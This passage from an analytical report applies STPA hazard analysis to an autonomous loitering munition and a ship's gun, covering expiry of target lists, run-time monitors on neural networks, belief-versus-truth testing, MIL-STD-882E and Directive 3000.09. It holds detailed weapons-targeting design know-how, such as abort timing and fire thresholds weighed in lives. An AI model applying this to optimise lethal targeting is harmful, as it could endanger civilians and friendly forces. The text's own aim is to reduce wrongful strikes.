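The analysts also need constraints that apply when an earlier one has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* writes these as "if-then" statements about what the system does once it is in a hazardous state. For H-1, the first constraint is that the weapon system must not apply force to anything except a lawful, authorised target. The second might be that if a munition is already diving on the wrong object, it must abort. The third might be that if it has struck the wrong object, every other munition with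 the same target list must hold fire until headquarters has checked the list.

### Constraints against outdated and wrong beliefs

Each kind of cause calls for a different constraint, and each constraint costs the army something:

| Cause | Constraint | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A belief or permission goes out of date | Every belief and permission expires, and the munition must not strike on an expired one | Missed targets when updates are late or the enemy jams them |
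| The surroundings change after the last image | The camera takes one image just before commit and another just before the last moment for an abort | More aborted dives, which use up fuel |
| Feedback stops | The specification sets a response to the loss of each signal in each phase of the attack | An enemy who can block a signal can trigger the response |
| An object fits no class, or nobody has checked a fact | "Unknown" blocks a commit | Missed radars of unfamiliar appearance |
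| The target profile fits the wrong object | Two sources that fail for different reasons must agree | Missed radars that only one source recognises |

An **expiry time** has to fit the rate of updates. Suppose headquarters compiles and sends a new list of friendly positions every 3 minutes, and each list expires 10 minutes after it is compiled. The munition can then miss two lists in a row and still attack. If the enemy jams the link for longer, the munition stops attacking. An expiry time of 30 minutes would make jamming less useful but would leave friendly troops who have captured a radar in danger for longer. The list has to be valid at impact, so the software must commit at least 20 seconds before the list expires.

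The commander's authorisation can expire in the same way. If the operator has to renew it every few minutes, a withdrawn authorisation lasts 10 minutes at most instead of two hours. But each renewal must follow a new check, otherwise an old list or permission could be renewed indefinitely. No one should be able to switch expiry off, as the operators did in the missile defence example by deselecting every rule for dropping old tracks.

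Getting a fresh observation is easy if the camera can take an image on demand instead of every 10 seconds. It is harder to decide how much open ground to require before commit, because a wide circle means fewer attacks and a narrow one means more aborted dives. In either case, the software should not commit unless it has enough fuel for an abort, which also prevents UCA-7.

The **response to lost feedback** often depends on a single word in the specification. A munition that must "abort if the camera shows a person" will continue its dive when the camera fails. One that must "abort unless the camera shows that nobody is there" will break off. The right response also depends on timing. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's take-off, in which stopping becomes more dangerous than continuing after a point called V1. An automatic brake that responds to every doubt by braking would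 be safe before V1 and could kill people after it. The munition's equivalent comes 5 seconds before impact:

| Lost feedback | Before commit | First 15 seconds after commit | Last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Hold fire | Abort | Nothing works |
| Data link | Hold fire once a list or permission expires | Continue only if everything is still valid at impact | Nothing works |
| Satellite navigation | Hold fire if the target could be outside the area | Abort if the target could be outside the area | Nothing works |
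| State of the warhead | Hold fire and warn the operator | Continue, and treat the warhead as live if it does not explode | The same |

The response to a command also has to finish. Pereira and colleagues describe a possible design error in which the launch station cuts power to an interceptor's flight computer before the abort sequence is complete, so the computer never makes the interceptor safe even though it received the right command.

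The software has to keep an **"unknown" value** at every stage of processing. Programmers commonly store a fact such as "person nearby" as true or false and start it at false, so "false" can mean either that the camera saw nobody or that it has not looked yet. Adding "unknown" as a third value separates the two cases. The developer must also decide how unusual an object has to look before the classifier labels it unknown, which requires trials with objects that were not in the training data.

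Requiring **independent evidence** is the most demanding of these constraints. In the earlier example, with 10 radars and 1,000 other vehicles, 32% of the classifier's nominations were right. If a second source that makes different mistakes confirms 95% of the correct nominations and only 10% of the false ones, an average of 9 radars and 2 other vehicles remain, so 82% of the remaining nominations are right. The second source must also be able to check the fact in doubt. A camera, for example, cannot confirm who is using a radar.

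### Monitors that limit a learned component

Nobody can write out the rules that a neural network has learned, so engineers cannot check them line by line. They can instead use run-time assurance, in which a simpler program between the network and the machine checks each command and changes or blocks the dangerous ones.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to such a design at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022). In their planned flight test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A monitor keeps the wingman away from the lead and inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the wingman exceeds limits such as speed or roll. The pilot can also take over at any time.

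Some monitors switch to a prepared manoeuvre when the aircraft nears a limit. The one in this study is a filter, which makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. If *u*₀ is the network's command and *x* is the state of the aircraft, the filter sends the command *u* that solves:

minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*‖² subject to *Bᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every safety limit *i*

An aircraft can be inside every limit but already moving too fast to stay there, so each *Bᵢ* restricts how fast it may approach a limit, more tightly as the limit gets closer. A munition's filter might let the munition approach the edge of its area at 40 metres per second from 400 metres away, at 10 from 100 metres, and not at all at the edge. A commit is a yes-or-no command, so its monitor could only pass or block it.

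The *x* in the formula is the measured state. If satellite navigation is wrong by 150 metres, the filter can let the munition cross the boundary by 150 metres while every check passes. The flight-test design has this weakness because its network, monitor and envelope monitor all receive the same position reports from the aircraft. One wrong report can cause errors in all three. Hobbs and colleagues have the monitor reject values that are unreasonable given recent history and the aircraft's limits. This would catch a sudden jump, but perhaps not a slow drift like that of the Patriot's clock at Dhahran. Their other safeguard is the safety pilot, who can look out of the window. The munition has nobody on board, so its monitor needs its own sensor.

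The study also specifies what happens when a signal is missing. If the network sends no command, the monitor uses the network's last one, and if there has never been one, it defaults to the aircraft continuing its present manoeuvre. If the monitor sends no signal, the safety pilot gets control. Reusing the last command makes sense for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but a munition's monitor should never reuse an old "commit".

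Hobbs and colleagues let the designers set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms. The flight test was hypothetical and assumed daylight, good weather and no enemy, so the study provides requirements but no evidence of how well the monitor works.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured results, though only in a driving simulator. Their method corrects the perceived state before the controller acts on it. Their car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, using two neural networks to interpret the camera images. They drove it for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. They used these pairs to train another network to produce a set of possible true states for each perceived one. The controller then acts as though the riskiest state in the set were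 true. If the vehicle ahead could be anywhere from 20 to 30 metres away, the controller acts as though it were 20 metres away.

They tried three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe, which makes 54 scenarios:

| What the controller received | Scenarios that ended safely |
|---|---|
| The true state, from the simulator | 54 of 54 |
| The perceived state | 9 of 54, all in clear weather |
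| The corrected state | 42 of 54 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe. Those 33 runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe just by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues prove that the method keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and the controller meets certain conditions. In new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and they attribute all 12 remaining failures to sets that missed it. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and none with another, so the controller probably mattered too.

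The method also needs states to be ordered by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. For example, braking early for a car that turns out to be further away does little harm. The munition usually has a similar order, because holding fire is usually safe. A ship under attack has no such order, because an approaching object could be a missile or a friendly aircraft, and firing is safe only in the first case and holding fire only in the second.

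### When holding fire is the dangerous choice

Nearly all the constraints above make the munition hold fire when there is doubt. On a ship's defensive gun, the same constraints could let a missile through (H-5), and an enemy who learned how to create doubt could defeat the gun without damaging it. Monitors do not solve this problem, because a monitor that blocks doubtful shots also blocks some necessary ones.

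A little arithmetic shows what the navy has to decide. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *M* the expected number of deaths if the gun holds fire against a real missile, and *F* the expected number if it fires at an aircraft instead. Holding fire costs *pM* lives on average and firing costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so firing costs fewer when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is 20, the threshold depends heavily on what else might be flying there:

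| If the object is not a missile, it is | *F* | Fire only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed drone | 0 | 0% |
| A fighter with a crew of two | 2 | 9% |
| An airliner with 150 people on board | 150 | 88% |

No navy should put this formula in a gun. It treats the lives of sailors and passengers as interchangeable, and it needs a reliable value of *p*, which a classifier's confidence score does not provide. The law also requires feasible checks before an attack whatever the sum comes to. But the table does show why one threshold for all situations will be wrong in most of them. Designers can vary the rule in several ways:

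| Rule | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By target type | The gun fires by itself only at objects that fly lower and faster than any crewed aircraft would | A slow missile gets more time, and broad criteria catch friendly aircraft |
| By area | The gun fires by itself only where there is no civil or friendly traffic | Somebody strays into the area, or the traffic information is old |
| By threat | The gun fires by itself only while the ship is under attack | The crew or the software switches modes too late, or forgets to switch back |
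| By time left | The gun waits until the last moment at which firing still works | There is no second chance if the gun misses or jams |

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was following a rule based on target type, and the rule's criteria were too broad. Rules based on area don't rely on the classifier, but they need current traffic information that has an expiry time, as the munition's list does.

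Rules that depend on the threat add another belief, "we are under attack", which can also be out of date. Software that changes modes by itself is what Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, call a self-adaptive system. They note that a mode may be safe only under certain conditions, so analysts must ask what happens if the software does not detect that those conditions have ended. They also describe a sensor network whose planning software cannot satisfy all of its conflicting goals and so produces no plan. Some sensors then lose contact, and security staff are never told of an incident. A gun with two conflicting rules could fail to fire in the same way, so its specification has to state which rule takes priority.

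Waiting before firing is often the easiest improvement. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 50 seconds to arrive from 15 kilometres away. If the gun has to open fire when the missile is 3 kilometres away, the crew have 40 seconds to call the object by radio, launch decoys and compare it with the list of expected flights. Such a delay might have saved the Tornado. The crew must know in advance how long they can wait, because they will fire early if they have to guess.

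Where the navy controls the airspace, keeping friendly and civil aircraft away from the gun would be better still, because it avoids the dilemma. Elsewhere, a rule based on area, combined with waiting, seems a better start than a rule based on threat. The area rule and the waiting can both be tested in peacetime, whereas the crew will find out only in an attack whether they switch modes correctly.

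### Tests that make belief and truth disagree

In the driving experiment, the controllers would have passed every scenario if the tester had given them only true beliefs, but most of the scenarios were unsafe with real perception.

Leveson and Thomas derive test cases from the loss scenarios. For the munition, this means that testers set the true state and the believed state separately:

| True state | How the testers create the false belief | Required result |
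|---|---|---|
| Friendly troops hold the radar | They block all lists that include it | The munition holds fire once its last list expires |
| A farmer stands 60 metres from the radar | They freeze the camera on an earlier image | The munition rejects the image as old and holds fire |
| The commander has withdrawn authorisation | They jam the data link | The munition holds fire once the last renewal expires |
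| The two hours end in 15 seconds | They set the munition's clock 30 seconds slow | The munition detects the error and does not commit |
| An enemy radar stands alone, with friendly pilots in range of its missiles | They add a false detection of a person | The munition holds fire and tells the operator why, so that the pilots can turn back |

The last test checks for the opposite mistake, in which caution causes the hazard. Without such cases, a test programme would favour a munition that never attacks.

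Testers can create a false belief by altering the data, as in the table, or they can stage the real situation and run the system on its own sensor readings. They need both methods. Altered data show whether the software handles old or missing information, but testing whether the camera detects a man under a tree requires placing a dummy there.

The developer should test timing in a series of runs. A dummy enters the 100-metre circle one second after commit in the first run, two seconds after in the second, and so on up to 20 seconds. The developer can then compare the delay at which the abort stops working with the calculated limit.

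The software cannot pass some of these tests. If a recent list wrongly omits a friendly radar, the munition will attack the radar because its onboard data is all recent and consistent. This failure is still useful because it shows that protection has to come from outside the software, such as from the troops or headquarters. Testers should record it as an open hazard rather than change the test so that the munition passes.

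Tests bring their own hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend applying STPA to the test programme as well, because testers create conditions that normal use avoids. For example, a munition given a deliberately false target list for a test must not carry a live warhead, and someone must remove the list afterwards.

### What an analysis should flag

Reviewers need to recognise these problems in other people's documents. Several entries in the list below also appear in Diemert and Weber's checklist, which includes missed and delayed updates, wrong stored models, outdated goals and fail-safe actions that never start. They applied their method to three systems and found 8 unsafe control actions in a water heater, 29 in a sensor network and 45 in an underwater vehicle. They usually wrote only one or two scenarios for each action, and they did not test whether other analysts would get the same results.

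| Finding | Sign by which a reviewer recognises it |
|---|---|
| A hazard or context depends on a belief | It contains words such as "detected", "classified" or "identified" |
| A belief never goes out of date | The specification gives no maximum age, or keeps the last value until a new one arrives |
| Old information looks new | The time stamp records when the data arrived or when someone last opened the record |
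| Silence counts as evidence | No reply means "enemy", or no message means "still authorised" |
| The software cannot record ignorance | A safety-critical fact has only two possible values |
| A safety margin ignores movement | The distance checked at commit equals the distance required at impact |
| The target profile cannot establish status | No sensor or message would change if the object changed hands or its crew surrendered |
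| Two safeguards share a weakness | Both trace back to the same camera, list or position report |
| A person can stop the attack only on paper | Nobody has measured how long it takes, or the screen looks the same when the target is wrong |
| An abort does not last | The software can commit to the same target again, with the same beliefs |
| Someone can switch off a safeguard | The analysis does not cover every combination of settings |
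| The analysis ignores the danger of holding fire | The "not given" entry for commit is empty, without a reason |
| Constraints conflict | Two rules require opposite actions in the same situation, and neither has priority |
| A limit on use is too vague to follow | A warning mentions "long" or "crowded" conditions without a number |
| Tests cover only true beliefs | The test records have no separate entry for the true state |

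A sign is only a reason to look more closely. Two safeguards that share a camera may still be adequate if a third doesn't use it, and a fact that cannot change during the mission needs no expiry time.

### One finding from loss to acceptance

The captured radar is a good example to follow through, because no single constraint solves it.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-2: Death or injury of friendly forces |
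| Hazard | H-1: The weapon system applies force to an object that is not a lawful, authorised target |
| Unsafe control action | UCA-2: The software commits when the object is not an enemy military radar |
| Scenario | Friendly troops capture a radar and leave it running. They report it to headquarters 5 minutes later, but the enemy is jamming the data link. The munition's list omits the radar, so the software treats it as the enemy's and commits |
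| Constraint | The software must not commit to a radar that friendly troops hold |
| Requirements | Headquarters sends a new list every 3 minutes. The munition does not strike on a list more than 10 minutes old. Troops switch off a captured radar at once and leave it off until headquarters confirms that every munition in the area has the new list |
| Test | With a dummy warhead, testers place a friendly radar in the area and block every list that includes it. The munition must hold fire once its last list expires. They then send a fresh list that omits the radar, to confirm that only switching it off protects the troops |
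| Remaining risk | The munition strikes before the troops switch off the radar, or they do not know the rule |
| Person who accepts it | The commander of the land forces in the operation |

The first two requirements reduce the danger but do not remove it. Headquarters does not learn of the capture for 5 minutes, so a list it compiled just before then still omits the radar. If the enemy starts jamming after that list arrives, the munition can use it for another 10 minutes. The troops are therefore in danger for up to 15 minutes, compared with up to two hours in the draft design. If they never report the capture, each new list also omits the radar, and the danger can last until the mission ends.

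Switching off the radar works without a report or a data link, because the munition searches for a radar signal. The troops are then in danger only until someone finds the switch, or for up to 20 seconds longer if the munition has already committed. But soldiers must remember this rule during a fight. Leveson and Thomas accept that designers must pass on to operators any scenario they cannot remove, but criticise projects that use procedures to patch a design flaw found too late. The army could improve on the rule by giving its troops portable friend-or-foe transmitters to attach to captured equipment.

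The commander of the land forces should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because the commander answers for the soldiers who could be hit and can order the training that the rule needs. The munition's project manager should not make this decision, because the manager has an interest in avoiding delay and is not responsible for those soldiers. The commander should see the 15 minutes and the unlimited case in writing before deciding. If the developer later extends the list's expiry time to 30 minutes to resist jamming, the 15 minutes become 35, and the commander has to decide again.

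## Judging whether the analysis is good enough

A reviewer of the munition's analysis receives tables of hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. The list of findings to flag helps the reviewer find faults in what the analysts wrote, but is less useful for finding what they left out. The reviewer also needs to know how far to trust STPA itself and which official rules the analysis must satisfy.

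### How STPA compares with the older methods

Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that, in every comparison, STPA found everything that fault trees, FMEA and similar methods found, along with many more scenarios, and took less time and money. They also report that in some comparisons the analysts weren't told that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. The handbook gives no references, so readers cannot check these claims.

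Many of the comparisons between STPA and other methods that a reader can check come from Leveson, her colleagues or her students. In 2014, for instance, she and four colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aircraft industry's recommended safety process, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. They reported that STPA found hazards that ARP 4761 had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. They may well be right, but people who compare their own method with a rival's know what the rival missed and what they hope to find.

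A controlled experiment avoids some of this. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart derive software safety requirements for three systems. They divided the students at random into groups A, B and C, with seven in each. Every group used every method once, each time on a different system:

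| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | C | B | A |
| Anti-lock brakes | B | A | C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A | C | B |

Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method. It then had two hours to analyse the system and agree on a single list of requirements. The students did not know the hypotheses, and nobody graded their work.

| Average per task | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
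|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both older methods, and the differences were statistically significant. It was also significantly slower, which contradicts the handbook, at least for beginners.

The first row of results is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find. Here the three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement or the count included shared ones more than once. Each figure is therefore a method's share of the combined output. It doesn't show how many requirements all three groups missed, and a group could raise its score by writing down trivial ones.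 Time matters too. The STPA groups wrote about 36% more than the FMEA groups but worked 23% longer, so their lead per minute was only about 10%. (They used nearly all of the two hours, and might have found more with a third.)

For the second row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, partly using a classification of control flaws from Leveson's own book. This gives an advantage to a method built around those flaws.

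The students rated the diagrams and tables of the older methods as easier to understand than STPA's, but found FMEA awkward for documenting software requirements. The paper's abstract reports no difference in how applicable the students found the methods, but its results show that they rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (*p* = 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 1,000).

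Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that their 21 participants were few and may not represent professionals. Only five had any background in safety analysis, and the comparison of effectiveness rests on nine group reports, three for each method. Nobody checked whether the extra requirements would have prevented an accident, or how many of them dealt with software that acts correctly given an inaccurate model of the situation. The experiment gives reason to expect more requirements from STPA than from a fault tree in a first attempt at analysing software, but it does not justify dropping FMEA for the munition's motor and control surfaces, which can physically break.

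### What a complete analysis leaves out

Pereira and colleagues considered an assessment complete once the assessors had examined every control action. That gives a reviewer something definite to check, and the munition's analysis fails the check. Its 29 unsafe control actions cover only eight of the 15 commands:

| Controller | Commands analysed | Commands not yet analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Authorise an area, withdraw authorisation, approve more time | Approve a new target list |
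| Operator | Abort, extend mission, update target list | Load mission data, launch, recall |
| Software | Commit, abort | Steer, arm, disarm |

The same gap appears when the reviewer works back from the hazards. None of the 29 entries leads to H-4, in which the munition comes too close to friendly aircraft. That hazard arises mainly from steering, which the analysts have not examined.

Even if the analysts finished the other seven commands, the analysis would be complete only for the control structure they drew and the contexts they thought of. It would miss the commands of anyone left out of the diagram. The draft diagram omitted the troops who capture a radar, although the analysts later gave them the job of switching it off. The analysts also gave headquarters the job of confirming that the radar may go back on. Both jobs are new control actions, and both can be unsafe. If headquarters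 confirms while one munition still has an old list, that munition may attack the radar as soon as the troops switch it on [H-1]. A reviewer should ask whether the analysts went back to the control structure after writing the constraints, because any constraint that gives someone a new duty also adds a command.

Contexts are harder to check because the tables have no blank row for a fact that nobody considered. Reviewers can look for such facts in accident reports on similar weapons, in interviews with the people who wrote the software, and in the experience of troops who have worked near such weapons. If a known accident matches nothing in the analysis, at least one fact or controller is probably missing.

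### Would another team find the same things?

Critics object that the results of STPA depend on who does the analysis, and the published evidence does little to answer them. The Stuttgart experiment could not measure how much two STPA teams would differ on the same task, because only one group applied each method to each system. Defenders usually reply that other people can audit the analysts' record, but an auditor who reads only that record will tend to miss what the analysts missed.

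A project can measure the problem by giving the same design documents to a second team and keeping the two apart. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ unsafe control actions and *m* of them match, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a second team examines the same eight commands and finds 24 unsafe control actions, 20 of which match the original 29. The first team therefore found 20 of the second team's 24, or 83%. If the first team found the same share of all the unsafe control actions, the total is about 35. Together the teams have found 33, so about two are probably still missing. If only eight had matched, the estimated total would be 87, with 45 found and 42 missing.

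The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and every entry is equally easy to find. But both teams will find the civilian near the target, and both may miss the captured radar, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate. Somebody also has to decide which entries match. Still, little overlap between the two lists is a clear warning, and a large overlap is better evidence of thoroughness than a single team's assurance. A second team also costs little compared with a flight test of the weapon.

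### Analysis without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson defends this by arguing that nobody has a meaningful failure rate for a flaw in a specification, and that a made-up number may persuade people to ignore a real problem. She has a point in the case of the captured radar, because how often troops capture a radar and leave it running depends on the battle, and data from past wars may not apply to future ones.

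However, some probabilities make a large difference and can be estimated. In the earlier example, 98% of the munition's nominations were right in an area full of radars, but only 32% were right in an area with few. An analysis that recorded only "the software misclassifies a vehicle" would apply equally to both areas, so a commander choosing between them needs the percentages too.

The US military also needs a rating to decide who may accept a risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012, with an amendment in 2023. It combines the severity of a mishap with its probability in a risk matrix. A possible death is in the highest severity category, "catastrophic", so the probability decides the rest:

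| Probability of a catastrophic mishap | Risk level | Who accepts the risk under Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The acquisition chief of the service |
| Remote | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |

The standard requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Accepting the risk of a strike on friendly troops therefore requires the army's agreement if the programme rates the strike "remote", but the programme's own manager can accept it alone if the rating is "improbable". There may be no data to support choosing one rating over the other, which is a strong reason to check how the programme arrived at it.

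Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, try to join STPA to this matrix. They argue that the conventional matrix overlooks hazards that nobody can quantify until an accident reveals them. Their version keeps a scale for severity but replaces probability with the effectiveness of the measures against each risk. A change to the design counts for more than a device that detects the problem and responds, which in turn counts for more than training and procedures. Analysts can rate individual scenarios or whole hazards. Gregorian and Yoo apply both approaches to a future military helicopter and designed the matrix to comply with MIL-STD-882E. (Leveson supervised the thesis and the US Army paid for the research, so this is again work from close to the method's developers.)

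A reviewer could apply such a matrix to the captured radar immediately. The rule that troops must switch the radar off is a procedure, so it gets the weakest rating. The rating does not depend on an estimate of how often soldiers capture radars, so the programme cannot improve it by declaring the event improbable.

The weakness is that effectiveness and probability are different things. Suppose that one dangerous situation arises 100 times in a campaign and a design feature stops 99% of the resulting strikes, while another arises once in ten campaigns and a procedure stops half:

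| | Times per campaign | Share stopped | Wrong strikes per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common situation, design feature | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Rare situation, procedure | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The matrix would rate the second as the worse risk if the severity were equal, though the first causes 20 times as many wrong strikes. Analysts should therefore use effectiveness to judge whether they have dealt with a scenario properly, and add an estimate of how often the situation arises if they have a basis for one. Otherwise, they should write "unknown" instead of "improbable".

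### Too many findings to read

Eight commands produced 29 unsafe control actions, and each of those actions may have several loss scenarios. A full analysis of the munition could easily run to hundreds of entries, and a programme manager may read only the first twenty.

Ranking unsafe control actions by loss helps, but grouping them by cause usually helps more. An out-of-date list of friendly positions can cause UCA-2 (committing to the wrong object), UCA-12 (extending the mission before replacing the list) and UCA-13 (not updating the list). One expiry time limits the danger in all three, so the manager has one decision to make. The full table should remain available because the three actions do not share all their causes. For example, a recent list that is wrong can also lead to UCA-2, and an expiry time does not prevent that.

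A long list of unsafe control actions can repeat a few ideas in different words. The reviewer can take ten entries at random and ask what the engineers would do differently because of each. If the answer is the same for several entries, the analysts should merge them. If there is no answer for an entry, its context is probably too vague.

### Learned components and language models

Most published work that applies STPA to artificial intelligence adapts the method or works through an example, as do the studies by Hobbs and colleagues and by Diemert and Weber. Such studies show that analysts can treat a learned component as a controller and derive requirements for it, but they do not establish how many of its dangerous behaviours the analysts would catch.

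Learned components also make STPA's loss scenarios harder to write. STPA explains many unsafe actions by a false process model, and in ordinary software an analyst can find the stored value that was false. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no stored value for "person nearby". Analysts can still identify the unsafe control actions, because the contexts of those actions describe the world, not the network's internal state. But in the loss scenarios they can say only what the network did and in which conditions, not which false value led to the action. For a weapon, this is a reason to prefer a design that classifies objects in one component and decides in another, so that people can inspect the classifications passed between them.

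Language models can do some of the clerical work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* uses them to help complete and trace an analysis. A similar tool could have flagged that no entry leads to H-4, and could also search for contexts that contain "detected" or "classified". The results are easy to verify, since a person can confirm a missing link in seconds.

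Using a model to propose new hazards is riskier, because it produces fluent entries even when it lacks information about the system. No model could have found the permanently active tracks in the missile defence example, because the documents did not mention them. A long, well-worded table may also make the human analysts stop looking. A project should not treat two runs of the same model as two independent teams in the formula above, because both runs are likely to miss the same hazards. The project should record which entries came from a model and who checked them. It should also test the model on a system that has had a known accident, using documents that do not mention the accident.

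### What MIL-STD-882E requires of software

MIL-STD-882E recognises that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a software function will fail. For software it therefore replaces probability with five control categories, which depend on how much authority the software has and whether anything else can intervene. The munition's functions might fall into them like this:

| Category | What the software does | Example |
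|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can intervene in time | Commit, when the data link has a 5-second delay |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | Commit, when the delay is 2 seconds and the operator can see the mistake |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that another controller must complete, or has independent back-ups | Commit, if a person had to approve each attack |
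| 4. Influential | Supplies information for decisions but does not directly control the danger | A search report that the commander reads after the mission |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no effect on safety | A log of engine hours |

The category and the severity together determine how thoroughly the developer must examine the software. When a mishap could kill someone, categories 1 and 2 both require the most rigorous level: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety testing. Claiming category 2 because the operator has an abort button therefore doesn't reduce the work required for the commit function. The claim still matters because everyone will take it to mean that a safeguard exists. The reviewer should ask for the measured delay, because the munition belongs in category 1 if the delay exceeds 3.5 seconds each way.

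Rigour of this kind helps developers find code that departs from its requirements, but it is less certain to reveal a requirement that is wrong. The standard defines a hazard broadly enough to include a strike on a captured radar, and calls for analysis of the requirements. But its functional hazard analysis task starts from functions that fail or malfunction, and a munition can attack a captured radar without either happening. A developer could therefore complete the task conscientiously without considering this case. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for hazards without malfunctions, fills a similar gap for automated driving. Until the military standard has an equivalent, the contract should explicitly call for analysis of unsafe actions that conform to the specification.

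### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People often misread it as a ban, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that it neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

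The 2023 version kept that approach. According to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack. The loitering munition would need the review, but the ship's gun would not, even though the gun can shoot down an airliner. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy, also lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

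The directive defines two terms that matter for conforming but unsafe actions. A "failure" is a loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its possible causes include jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The strike on the captured radar is clearly an unintended engagement, but it is arguable whether it is a failure, since the munition performed as designed but not as the commander intended. A reviewer should insist on the term "unintended engagement" because it depends on what the weapon hit.

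Even that wording depends on intent. When commanders approve a strike on a building because a database lists it as a military headquarters, they intend to hit that building, and the directive does not make clear whether the engagement counts as unintended if there is a school on the site. H-1 avoids this problem because it refers to what the object is.

The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is the one to use, but an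 analysis that will take a year should not rely on any single clause of it.

Other recent guidance is already changing how safety reviews work. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists several of its rules:

- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
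- Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- Officials will give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk.

(In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same guidance, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

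Weighing delay is reasonable, since a base without a working defence is exposed to H-5. The rule on repeated reviews is more worrying. Suppose the army approves a gun to defend an airfield, and six months later a friendly unit nearby starts flying the same model of drone as the enemy. The gun and its use are the same as before, but a shot that would have been safe at approval could now destroy a friendly drone. The rule works if "material change" includes changes in the surroundings, but if people read it as a change to the equipment, the review will miss hazards like this one.

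How closely programmes follow the Pentagon's guidance is a separate matter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials in October 2026, each involved with a different AI project. Some projects automatically identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

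| Finding | Officials |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI | 4 of 10 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so these ten projects cannot represent them all, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding instructions. The answers about monitoring are the most troubling for hazard analysis, because somebody has to notice when any of the analysis's assumptions stops being true, such as the assumption that friendly troops are not using captured radars. The office that helps staff learn the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

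### JSP 936 in the United Kingdom

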